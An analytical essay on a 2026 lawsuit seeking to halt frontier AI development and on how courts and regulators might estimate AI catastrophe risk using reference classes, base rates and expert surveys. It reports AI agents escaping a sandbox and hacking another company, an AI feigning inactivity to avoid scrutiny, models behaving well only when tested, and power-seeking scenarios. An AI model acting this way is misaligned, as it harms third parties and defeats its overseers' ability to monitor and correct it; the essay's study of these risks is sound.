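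Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with things that AI has already done. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform. OpenAI didn't find out for days. Other incidents include access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

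The groups then quote the companies' leaders, citing Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". They also cite a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Executives' statements are awkward for the companies, and a court could probably admit Amodei's against Anthropic because he heads the company. But they prove less than the groups suggest. Amodei didn't explain how he reached 25 per cent, and he wasn't estimating the effect of any of the five practices. A prospectus lists possible disasters partly to protect the company from later shareholder lawsuits. These statements are better evidence that the companies knew of a danger than of how large it is.

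According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reported no ruling five days later.

The groups must first show they have a right to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That might be enough, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the resources were not spent on the lawsuit itself.

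They would then have to prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair. The hacking incidents are their best evidence, since unauthorised access to computers can break the law and judges can examine what happened. But a judge would still have to decide whether a developer is responsible for something its model did without instructions.

The court would then decide whether to admit the predictions. *Daubert* doesn't bind California's courts, but they have a similar rule. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who predicted that a small dental implant company would have become a world leader and earned hundreds of millions of dollars. An expert who offers a probability of extinction without explaining it could expect the same objection. The groups would do better with witnesses who can explain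 why models escape and why more capable ones would do more damage. OpenAI's argument against Russell, that jurors might panic, would matter little because a judge would decide the case without a jury.

The court order the nonprofits want is the hardest part of their case to justify. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks they have strong evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for the order. He argues that showing AI is dangerous does not show that a court has the power to halt a whole field of technology. He also objects that the nonprofits tend to assume that AI can't be controlled because it isn't fully understood. California judges can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex policy questions that belong to legislators or agencies, and the companies would surely ask them to decline here.

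The evidence also doesn't fit the order very well, because the incidents involved existing models, which the companies could keep using under the proposed freeze. The groups would therefore have to prove that more capable models would cause much worse harm, and that stopping these five developers would prevent it even if other developers carried on.

State governments have asked for narrower orders. According to Claims Journal, Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge could order outside oversight on much weaker evidence than a freeze would require, because OpenAI could keep working and the overseers could learn more about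 the danger.

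## Which past events to compare AI with

A judge would ask an expert who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent how she got that figure, and she would probably compare AI with past events. The events she picks are her reference class, and the share of them that ended badly is the base rate. But AI belongs to many classes with different base rates.

In a hypothetical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 3 per cent of smokers have lung cancer, but only 0.1 per cent of people who exercise regularly do. If a patient both smokes and exercises, his doctor can't tell from these figures which one to use. She could narrow the group to people who do both, then to those who are also his age, and so on, but eventually the group would contain only the patient, and she would have no past cases to count.

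Philosophers had mostly treated the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every interpretation of probability that could guide decisions, including the subjective one. If a person's degrees of belief only have to be coherent, she doesn't need a reference class, but she gives nobody a reason to act on her numbers. If they also have to fit the evidence, for instance by matching how often similar events have happened, she must decide which events are similar. Devanesan (2023) makes a related argument about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, that calling a patient's probability a credence doesn't solve the problem.

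Hájek answered that a probability is always relative to some condition, so the 3 per cent for smokers and the 0.1 per cent for exercisers are both correct, each given its own condition. He accepted that people still have to work out which probability to act on.

### United States v. Shonubi

On 10 December 1991, customs officers at New York's JFK airport stopped Charles Shonubi, a toll collector returning from Nigeria. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His passport and absences from work showed that he had made seven earlier trips in 15 months, which he could hardly have afforded on his $12,000 salary. A jury convicted him of smuggling on the last trip, but under federal sentencing rules his punishment depended on the total amount he had smuggled, including on trips he had not been charged for.

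Judge Jack Weinstein multiplied the 427.4 grams of heroin from Shonubi's last trip by eight, the number of trips, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison for 3,419.2 grams. The sentencing range for the last trip alone was 78 to 97 months. The federal appeals court in New York overturned the sentence. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Cardamone (1993) accepted that Shonubi had probably carried heroin on every trip, but found no proof of how much. He said courts needed specific evidence of the quantity, such as drug records, admissions or testimony.

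Weinstein then called in statisticians. The prosecution's expert used records of 117 Nigerian couriers caught at JFK during the same period. They had carried an average of 432 grams each. He had a computer pick seven of them at random, add up their loads and repeat this 100,000 times. He concluded that Shonubi was 99 per cent likely to have carried at least 2,090 grams on the earlier trips.

The defence's expert, Michael Finkelstein, who in 1970 had proposed teaching jurors Bayes' theorem, objected that couriers may carry more as they gain experience, and that officers may be more likely to catch those with large loads. If so, the 117 recorded loads were a poor guide to what a beginner carried. David Schum, an expert appointed by the court, packed a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons to see how hard the job was. He assumed that Shonubi had started with the smallest load in the records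 and worked up to 427 grams. This gave a total of 1,930 grams for all eight trips, or 1,479 if he had learned more slowly.

Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With an added penalty for lying in court, he again reached a sentence of 151 months, and the appeals court again overturned it. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, wrote that the records showed what 117 other people had done. He ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams and the penalty for lying.

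That sentence treated Shonubi as if he had carried nothing on the earlier trips, which was almost certainly false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, statisticians who later reanalysed the records found that a total above 3,000 grams depended on a few unusual couriers, but he carried more than 1,000 grams even on the assumptions most favourable to him.

Newman preferred the less accurate figure because the sentencing rules punished uncharged conduct as severely as a conviction, and he wanted stronger protection for the defendant. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, likewise regards the demand for specific evidence as a political choice that protects personal autonomy. Like the others about individual guilt, this objection has little force against a rule that requires every AI developer to run tests.

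### Choosing a class by how well it predicts

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson pointed out in 2001 that Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, most of whom presumably smuggled no heroin. The reliability of the prosecution expert's 99 per cent figure depended on his decision to compare Shonubi with other couriers, which his calculation couldn't justify. Steele and Colyvan later argued that the model behind any evidence can be challenged, and that cases based only on statistics are the extreme example.

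Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, concluded that formulas are much less useful for explaining the value of evidence than the people who build them assume. A DNA profile may be rare in one population and common in another, and nothing in nature determines which population to use. Lawyers therefore have to argue about the reference class, and somebody has to judge who is right. Dale Nance accepted in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) that this problem is everywhere, but denied that it makes formal analysis useless, because an expert can choose one or more classes and explain why. Nance's position is more practical, because giving up statistics wouldn't avoid the problem. A juror deciding whether to trust an eyewitness also has to choose whether to compare that eyewitness with people who gave detailed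 descriptions or with people who were nervous.

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) proposes a way to make the choice of reference class less arbitrary. Suppose a statistician wants to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line through the data may miss a real pattern. A very wavy curve will fit these students closely but predict the next group badly, because it also fits random variation in the data. Statisticians call this overfitting. Cheng argues that a reference class can be too broad, like the straight line, or too narrow, like the wavy curve.

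Statisticians have formulas for balancing the two. One of the best known is the Akaike Information Criterion:

**AIC = 2k − 2 ln L**

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and *L* is the highest probability the model can give to what happened by adjusting those estimates. A lower score is better. Suppose 10 of 100 chemical plants have leaked, and an inspector wants to estimate the chance that an old plant will leak.

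| How she groups the plants | Leaks | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 10 of 100 | 67.0 |
| By age | 6 of 20 old plants, 4 of 80 new ones | 60.2 |
| By name | 6 of 50 from A to M, 4 of 50 from N to Z | 68.6 |

Grouping the plants by age improves the fit by more than the penalty for estimating a second rate, but grouping them by name doesn't, so she should use the 30 per cent rate for old plants. Grouping couriers by whether they are toll collectors would probably fail in the same way, since a courier's day job is unlikely to help predict how much heroin he swallows. Cheng's method ranks the classes that the two sides propose. He doesn't claim that it finds the best possible class, but a court needs only the ranking.

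Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, prefers to identify the features associated with the outcome and then use the cases that share all of them. But there may be too few such cases, or none. In an example he quotes, 99 per cent of Texans are millionaires, 1 per cent of philosophers are, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin says statisticians have not solved the problem of combining the two figures. Advanced AI raises the same problem, because there are records of dangerous technologies and of species that met more capable species, but no record of a technology more capable than the people who built it.

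### Four comparisons for AI

| Class | Share that ended in extinction | What it has in common with AI | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met more capable ones | Roughly 1 to 10 per cent a century | The more capable side can do harm without meaning to | People design AI and can test and change it |
| Dangerous technologies | No human extinction | People build them for profit or military advantage and can regulate them | Bombs and chemicals don't make plans or copy themselves |
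| Failed predictions of doom | None, by definition | People fear something nobody has seen | Many earlier prophets had no working system to study |
| Industrial transformations | No human extinction | They change whole economies faster than laws adapt | Steam engines and power grids didn't make decisions |

Tokson says that human dominance has raised the species extinction rate to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Biologists often put that historical level at about one extinction per million species a year. At those rates, a given species has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year, or roughly 1 to 10 per cent a century.

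This figure happens to resemble many estimates for AI, but slightly different classes give very different answers. Every other human species has died out since ours appeared, which suggests a rate of 100 per cent, while the example of chickens and cattle, now far more numerous than their wild ancestors were, suggests a rate near zero. Any of these figures would apply only after people had built an AI more capable than humans and failed to control it.

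No dangerous technology has killed everyone, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a traditional way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* trials without a disaster, it puts the chance of one on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, the chance that the next dangerous technology will kill everyone is about 8 per cent if there have been ten so far, and about 1 per cent if there have been a hundred.

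One could also count years. People have survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, so the same reasoning gives a 47 per cent chance (74/156) that these weapons destroy humanity in the 74 years to 2100. Because there are no such disasters in the record, the answer depends almost entirely on what one counts. Industrial accidents have real base rates, but they do much less harm.

Failed predictions of doom are the least useful events to compare AI with. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so the record would look just as reassuring even if some of the dangers had been serious. Warnings about disasters with survivors would be a fairer comparison. These include the engineers' warning about *Challenger* and the comet scare of 1910, and the share that came true depends on whose warnings one counts.

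There have been only a few industrial transformations, such as farming, steam power and electricity. They are a better guide to what AI may do to jobs than to whether people can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. They can fairly say they wanted general lessons rather than a probability, but their expectation that AI will stay manageable still depends partly on that comparison.

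### Precedents for losing control

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that choosing a reference class always involves intuition. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. But they think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit. They also think the usual comparisons provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

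Tokson disagrees. His precedents for misaligned AI include a system that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it instead, and another that learned to appear inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. He also points out that employees and companies often fail the people they are supposed to serve.

These cases are relevant to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong if they mean that no precedent is relevant. They are right that the precedents don't give us a probability of catastrophe. Tokson lists failures without saying how many systems behaved properly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from his list. In his two AI examples, people also noticed what the system had done. A catastrophe would require a system whose behavior people failed to notice in time or could not correct.

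### Rival models that fit the same record

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that more evidence may not settle the matter, even for someone who reasons perfectly. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific approach would reach about the same figure from the available evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid strike is canonical because observations of asteroids' orbits lead everyone towards the same estimate.

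The essay contrasts two analogies for superintelligence. A parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky compares it to an approaching asteroid, while a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Humanity's survival so far is about equally likely on either view, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. By Bayes' theorem, this evidence barely changes the odds people assign to one view over the other.

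In the essay's mathematics, simpler theories start with higher probabilities, and each extra binary digit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. How many digits a theory needs depends on the concepts a person begins with. Suppose one group of theories puts the risk of catastrophe at 90 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. If the high-risk theories are ten digits shorter in one person's concepts, and the low-risk theories are ten digits shorter in another's, then even after averaging over all the theories, the first person estimates the risk at about 90 per cent and the second at 1.1 per cent.

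New evidence may even make people disagree more. If an AI model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while another expects the scare to make governments act in time.

The argument depends on the likelihood ratio staying close to 1, which the essay assumes for AI but doesn't show. Researchers can check what theories about AI predict short of catastrophe, such as whether more capable models are harder to correct. The example is also awkward, because the essay acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom considers every risk from 1 to 99 per cent, and that he and Yudkowsky don't mainly disagree about the number.

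The essay's proposed remedy is more convincing. People with rival views should agree in advance on an event that would come before a catastrophe, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own.

### The security incidents of 2026

The incidents described in the San Francisco nonprofits' complaint might count as warnings. They include the July escape in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, access to an Australian healthcare database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

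A near miss is an event that goes part of the way towards an accident and then stops. Damage to the O-rings on earlier shuttle flights was a near miss, because worse damage of the same kind destroyed *Challenger*. The July escape went part of the way towards a loss of control, since the agents got past their limits and their developer didn't notice. But as far as anyone has reported, people never lost the ability to shut them down. The escape was a near miss for a much more damaging cyberattack, and only a distant one for extinction. The police report may not belong in the same class, since an AI system could file one without escaping.

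Three incidents that stopped short of catastrophe are also weak evidence that the next one will too. Even if each had a 63 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none did. Nobody believes the chance was that high, but the reasons for thinking it was lower come from knowing how the systems work.

The incidents have the same flaw as the records in Shonubi's case, which covered only couriers who got caught. Somebody had to detect and disclose each incident, and the plaintiffs then chose the ones that helped their lawsuit. To calculate a rate, a regulator would also need to know how many times similar agents had stayed within their limits. She could then predict how often similar models will escape in the next few months and which safeguards are likely to fail. She still couldn't predict how a far more capable model would behave, or whether people could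 stop it.

People also interpret the incidents in opposite ways, as the essay on canonical probabilities suggests they would. Yann LeCun blames poor design and poor oversight, which developers can fix. The nonprofits think the incidents show that more capable systems will be too dangerous to build. The two sides could test this by agreeing on what should happen after developers fix the known flaws. Suppose escapes are 20 per cent likely to continue at the same rate if LeCun is right, and 80 per cent likely if control is a deeper problem. If escapes did continue at that rate, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and someone who had given the deeper problem a 10 per cent chance should raise it to about 31 per cent. That would be a substantial change of view about whether AI can be controlled, though not directly about extinction.

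### What a regulator should disclose

Cheng's method can't choose a useful reference class for human extinction. Since extinction has never happened, a model that gives it a probability of zero fits the record perfectly, however one groups the cases. Adding groups increases the penalty for complexity without improving the fit, so the method would choose the broadest class and put the risk at zero. It would do the same for any unprecedented disaster, even on the day before it happened.

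Data could help regulators choose a comparison group for smaller events that happen often enough to count. If developers reported every escape by an AI model and every uneventful run, an agency could group the runs by the model's abilities, its access to the internet or the way people monitored it, and see which grouping best predicted later escapes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* gives this some support, arguing that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a comparison group when someone makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. Someone would still have to judge how the risk of escape relates to the risk of extinction.

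An agency that compares AI with past events should publish every class of events it considered, the rate each one gave and its reasons for preferring one. It should say whether it counted technologies, years or incidents, how it found the cases, and how they differ from AI. Companies and critics could then propose other classes, as opposing lawyers do in Cheng's scheme. In *Darling v. State*, a Florida murder case, a DNA expert also reported several rates, giving the frequency of a profile in each of several ethnic groups to which the killer might have belonged.

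The agency should also say whether its decision would change if it used a different class of past events. Shonubi's offence level was the same for any total from one kilogram up to three, so Weinstein didn't have to choose between Schum's two estimates. In the earlier example of a possibly dangerous AI model, compulsory testing was the best policy at any probability of danger between about 1 and 64 per cent. A regulator in that position could require tests whether she put the probability at 8 per cent, after counting ten technologies, or at 47 per cent, after counting years of nuclear weapons. If she relied on industrial transformations and put it at zero, she would not require them, and the public should know that her decision depended on that comparison.

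## Base-rate errors in court and in arguments about AI

After choosing a class of past events, a regulator still has to combine its base rate with what she knows about AI in particular. Lawyers and expert witnesses have made serious mistakes at this step, and people on both sides of the AI debate make the same ones.

### Three errors

Harnad (1996), in *Re: The Base Rate Fallacy*, quotes a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that he gets the colour right 80 per cent of the time. People tend to say there is an 80 per cent chance that the cab was blue, but the chance is 41 per cent. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 of the 15 blue cabs and mistake 17 of the 85 green ones for blue,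 so he would be right in 12 of the 29 cases where he said "blue".

Someone who answers 80 per cent has ignored the base rate, and someone who answers 15 per cent has used only the base rate and ignored the witness.

The prosecutor's fallacy, which also misled the jury in *Collins*, is mistaking the chance of the evidence given a hypothesis for the chance of the hypothesis given the evidence. Thompson and Schumann met an experienced prosecutor who thought that if a suspect shares the criminal's blood type, and 10 per cent of people have that type, he is 90 per cent likely to be guilty. By the same logic, if every lawyer owns a briefcase and so does one person in ten overall, a man with a briefcase is 90 per cent likely to be a lawyer. If the other evidence made the suspect 20 per cent likely to be guilty, the blood match would raise that to 71 per cent.

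They also gave 144 students a description of a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair in the robber's mask. Half read that there was a 2 per cent chance of a match if he was innocent, and 16 of those 72 put his guilt at exactly 98 per cent. The others read that 2 per cent of people had such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million. Only 3 of them answered 98 per cent, but 12 gave the match no weight, compared with 6 in the first group. The students read a summary rather than sitting through a trial, but they erred in different directions depending on how the expert stated the same fact.

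### Sally Clark

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, had two sons who died as babies, Christopher in December 1996 at 11 weeks and Harry in January 1998 at 8 weeks. The pathologist, Alan Williams, first blamed Christopher's death on a lung infection, but after Harry died he decided that neither death was natural. Prosecutors charged Clark with murder. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), while the boys were alive nobody had noticed an injury that made them suspect abuse, and the doctors at her trial disagreed about why the boys had died.

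Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, testified for the prosecution. He relied on a large study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the diagnosis doctors give when a baby dies suddenly and they can't find a cause. In families like the Clarks, with no smoker, at least one wage and a mother over 26, the study put the risk of a SIDS death at 1 in 8,543. Meadow multiplied this figure by itself and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million, so it would happen by chance about once a century in Britain. He compared it to backing an 80 to 1 outsider in the Grand National horse race and winning four years running. The judge warned jurors not to convict on statistics. In November 1999 they convicted Clark of both murders by ten votes to two.

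Squaring the figure is correct only if one cot death in a family makes a second no more likely. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that nobody had shown this, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors might put both children at risk. The 1 in 8,543 was also uncertain. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, which the statistician wrote for Clark's appeal, suggests the true risk could be three times higher, in which case the squared figure would be too low by a factor of nine.

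Even a correct figure wouldn't have shown that Clark was guilty, because double murder is very rare too. Dawid showed this by applying Meadow's method for cot deaths to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classed as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a chance of about 1 in 2.15 billion that two babies in the same family are murdered. By Meadow's logic, this would have proved Clark innocent, an argument Dawid also called spurious.

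The jury needed to know how likely murder was compared with cot death. In Dawid's invented example, 150 million families include 30 that lose two babies to cot death and 10 in which someone murders two. A family that has lost two babies is one of these 40, so the chance of murder is one in four. If the medical findings are five times as likely after murder as after cot death, the odds of murder rise from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of about 63 per cent, which is still far below the standard for a conviction.

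The comparison is harder with real data. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, cites the mathematician Ray Hill's estimate that a cot death makes another in the same family 10 to 22 times more likely than average. She puts the chance of a double cot death at roughly 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a double murder at less than half that. On those figures, the probability that Clark was innocent was more than two-thirds before any medical evidence was considered.

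In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, the philosopher Sesardic (2007) thinks the statisticians were too confident. He quotes several specialists who believed that cot deaths do not run in families, and argues from earlier studies that a first death makes a second at most about four times as likely. He also argues that some deaths recorded as cot deaths are hidden killings. Depending on how many are, a single cot death is between 3 and 16 times as common as the murder of a baby. If a parent has secretly killed one child, the next child lives with a killer, so squaring the murder rate makes even less sense than squaring the cot death rate.

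Using Sesardic's factor of four in Joyce's calculation lowers the probability of innocence from about 68 to 34 per cent. Sesardic is right that doctors, not statisticians, have to find out whether cot deaths run in families. But a calculation that changes this much with one disputed input couldn't have come close to proving murder, even though Meadow's figure had made murder look almost certain.

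Clark's first appeal failed in 2000 because the judges thought the other evidence against her was overwhelming. Her supporters then obtained test results, which Williams had never passed on, showing bacteria in the fluid around Harry's brain and spine. A specialist concluded that an infection had probably killed him. In January 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions, mainly because of this evidence, and later said that the statistics would probably have been sufficient grounds too. The statisticians' comparison of cot death with murder had not included infection.

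She had spent more than three years in prison. She died in 2007 of alcohol intoxication, according to MOJO Scotland's *On This Day, 2003*. The General Medical Council struck Meadow off the medical register in 2005. A court overturned that decision the next year, and the Council won only part of its appeal.

### When people may ignore a base rate

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, although psychology textbooks often treat neglect of base rates as a general human failing. People rely on base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when a problem can be put in terms of how often things happen, and when the base rate is reliable.

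He also argued that departures from Bayes' theorem are not always mistakes. An experimenter who marks an answer wrong assumes that the theorem's conditions hold and that the person answering shares the experimenter's goals. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable. In the cab puzzle, for example, someone who suspected that most of the green cabs stay in the garage at night would be right to trust the witness more than the textbook answer allows. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, called his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended Bayes' theorem as a useful standard.

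Koehler's argument applies well to AI, because nobody has a reliable base rate for AI catastrophe. A regulator who gives more weight to tests of a company's model than to the history of technology isn't committing a fallacy. But if she accepts a base rate and then ignores it once she has a test result, she makes the same mistake as the people who said 80 per cent.

### A safety test that raises the alarm

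Suppose 1 per cent of AI models are dangerous, and a safety test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 99 of the 990 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being dangerous, or about 8 per cent. A campaigner who announces that a flagged model is 90 per cent likely to be dangerous has committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

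A company would also be wrong to ignore the flag because most flags are false. The flag has raised the probability eightfold, which is a good reason to test again. If further tests are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a second flag raises the probability to 45 per cent and a third to 88 per cent. But tests can share a flaw, as siblings can share a gene. If the same harmless quirk sets off all three tests, the extra flags add very little evidence.

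Some false alarms depend on what counts as dangerous behaviour. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports tests of Jev, a detector of AI misbehaviour, on answers from a small language model. On one set of questions about lying, a version of Jev raised 13 false alarms. In 11 of them, the model had continued a user's draft that contained a false claim. Jev classified this as lying, but the benchmark's judge did not.

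The detector's median score across four sets of questions was 0.949, so it would typically rate a random deceptive answer as more suspicious than a random honest one about 95 per cent of the time. This score doesn't depend on how common deception is. To work out what share of the detector's flags are correct, a regulator would also need to know how common deception is and where Jev sets the threshold.

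Passing a test should normally be reassuring. In the example, only 1 of the 892 models that pass is dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. However, *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that models are getting better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, so a high score fits both a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only during tests. If dangerous models hid their behaviour so well that the test flagged 10 per cent of them, the same share as for safe models, a pass would leave the probability at 1 per cent.

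### Four quiet years

Chatbots have been in wide use since late 2022, and people sometimes take the absence of a catastrophe as proof that AI is safe. Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and assume that it stays the same. The chance of four quiet years is then (1 − *r*)⁴. By the usual 95 per cent standard, statisticians rule out a value of *r* only if it would have given the quiet years less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value they can't rule out is:

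**r = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53**

Four quiet years are therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 53 per cent a year.

This doesn't mean that the risk is near 53 per cent, since the same four years fit a risk of zero even better. Suppose someone thinks yearly risks of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent are equally likely. Four quiet years had a 66 per cent chance under the higher risk and a 99.6 per cent chance under the lower one, so she should reduce her confidence in the higher risk from 50 to about 40 per cent. A sceptic also commits the prosecutor's fallacy if he concludes that AI is almost certainly safe because safe AI would certainly have produced four quiet years.

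The years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence against a high risk if the risk changes over time, as it probably does. Hubinger thinks present models pose little risk, so he, like a sceptic, would have expected no catastrophe in the last four years.

Survivorship bias is a further problem because, as with failed predictions of doom, the record people look back on can't include their own extinction. Imagine 1,000 worlds in which AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, and another 1,000 in which it is harmless. After four years, people are still alive in about 62 of the dangerous worlds and in all the harmless ones, and the survivors in both groups have seen four years without a catastrophe.

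About 1,000 of the 1,062 surviving worlds are harmless, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind she lives in has reason to think hers is probably harmless. Another view is that survivors learn nothing from the clean record, since anyone able to check it was bound to find it clean. The first view is more convincing here, because people in the dangerous worlds had little chance of surviving, and she has learned that she did. Survival is not a sign of danger on either view.

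Survivorship bias distorts the record only for disasters that kill everyone. If AI had killed a million people, everyone would know, so the absence of such a disaster is ordinary evidence about the risk, though four years without one is weak evidence.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk step by step, as Tokson recommends. Carlsmith, who wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated the probability of six steps by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

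| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
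| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

**0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05**

Meadow multiplied as if the two deaths were unrelated, whereas Carlsmith's method allows for connections between the steps, though it is still hard to apply well. To estimate the fifth step, he had to imagine that AI had already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, then judge what would happen next. He warns that people may not adjust their beliefs enough when they do this, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. Small adjustments add up, and raising the third, fourth and fifth probabilities to 60, 80 and 60 per cent would bring the total to 14 per cent.

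In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10 per cent. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that builds on his model, reports finding no published explanation of which steps he had changed.

The number of steps also affects the answer, because people rarely give any step a probability close to 100 per cent. Ten steps at 70 per cent each make a catastrophe less than 3 per cent likely. A pessimist could make survival look just as unlikely by listing ten things that must all go right. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5 per cent, but he deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so the match is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect his estimate.

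*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey in which 42 people estimated the probability of each step, without the 2070 deadline and assuming that human-level AI gets built. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 per cent, but their direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2 per cent. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 per cent. The respondents may have underestimated how closely the steps are connected, or their direct estimates may have included other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

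The essay puts the risk at about 1.6 per cent, because people are very unsure about every step and one low probability is enough to make the product low. Suppose there are two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 per cent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 per cent. Three of the four are below 10 per cent, so the risk is probably low. But their average is 25 per cent, the same as multiplying the two steps' average probabilities of 50 per cent, and the expected-loss test needs the average. The essay makes a good case for finding out whether the risk is low or high, but not for using 1.6 per cent in that test.

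Carlsmith didn't put much weight on his total. It ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he used low and high estimates for each step, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

His 5 per cent leaves out any catastrophe that skips one of the six steps. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a less advanced system might seek power. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases like these. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, because he was studying only AI that seeks power for itself. If the missing routes together had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the total would be almost 10 per cent, even if all six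 of his numbers were right.

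## How accurate expert estimates are and whether elicitation improves them

Carlsmith's 5 per cent was one person's estimate. Other researchers have asked large groups, hoping that individual errors would partly cancel out. Some have tried expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' probabilities. Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100, so the best evidence about accuracy comes from the same people's forecasts of nearer events, and from whether answers stay consistent when researchers reword a question.

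### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023. It covered 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about extinction.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
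|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

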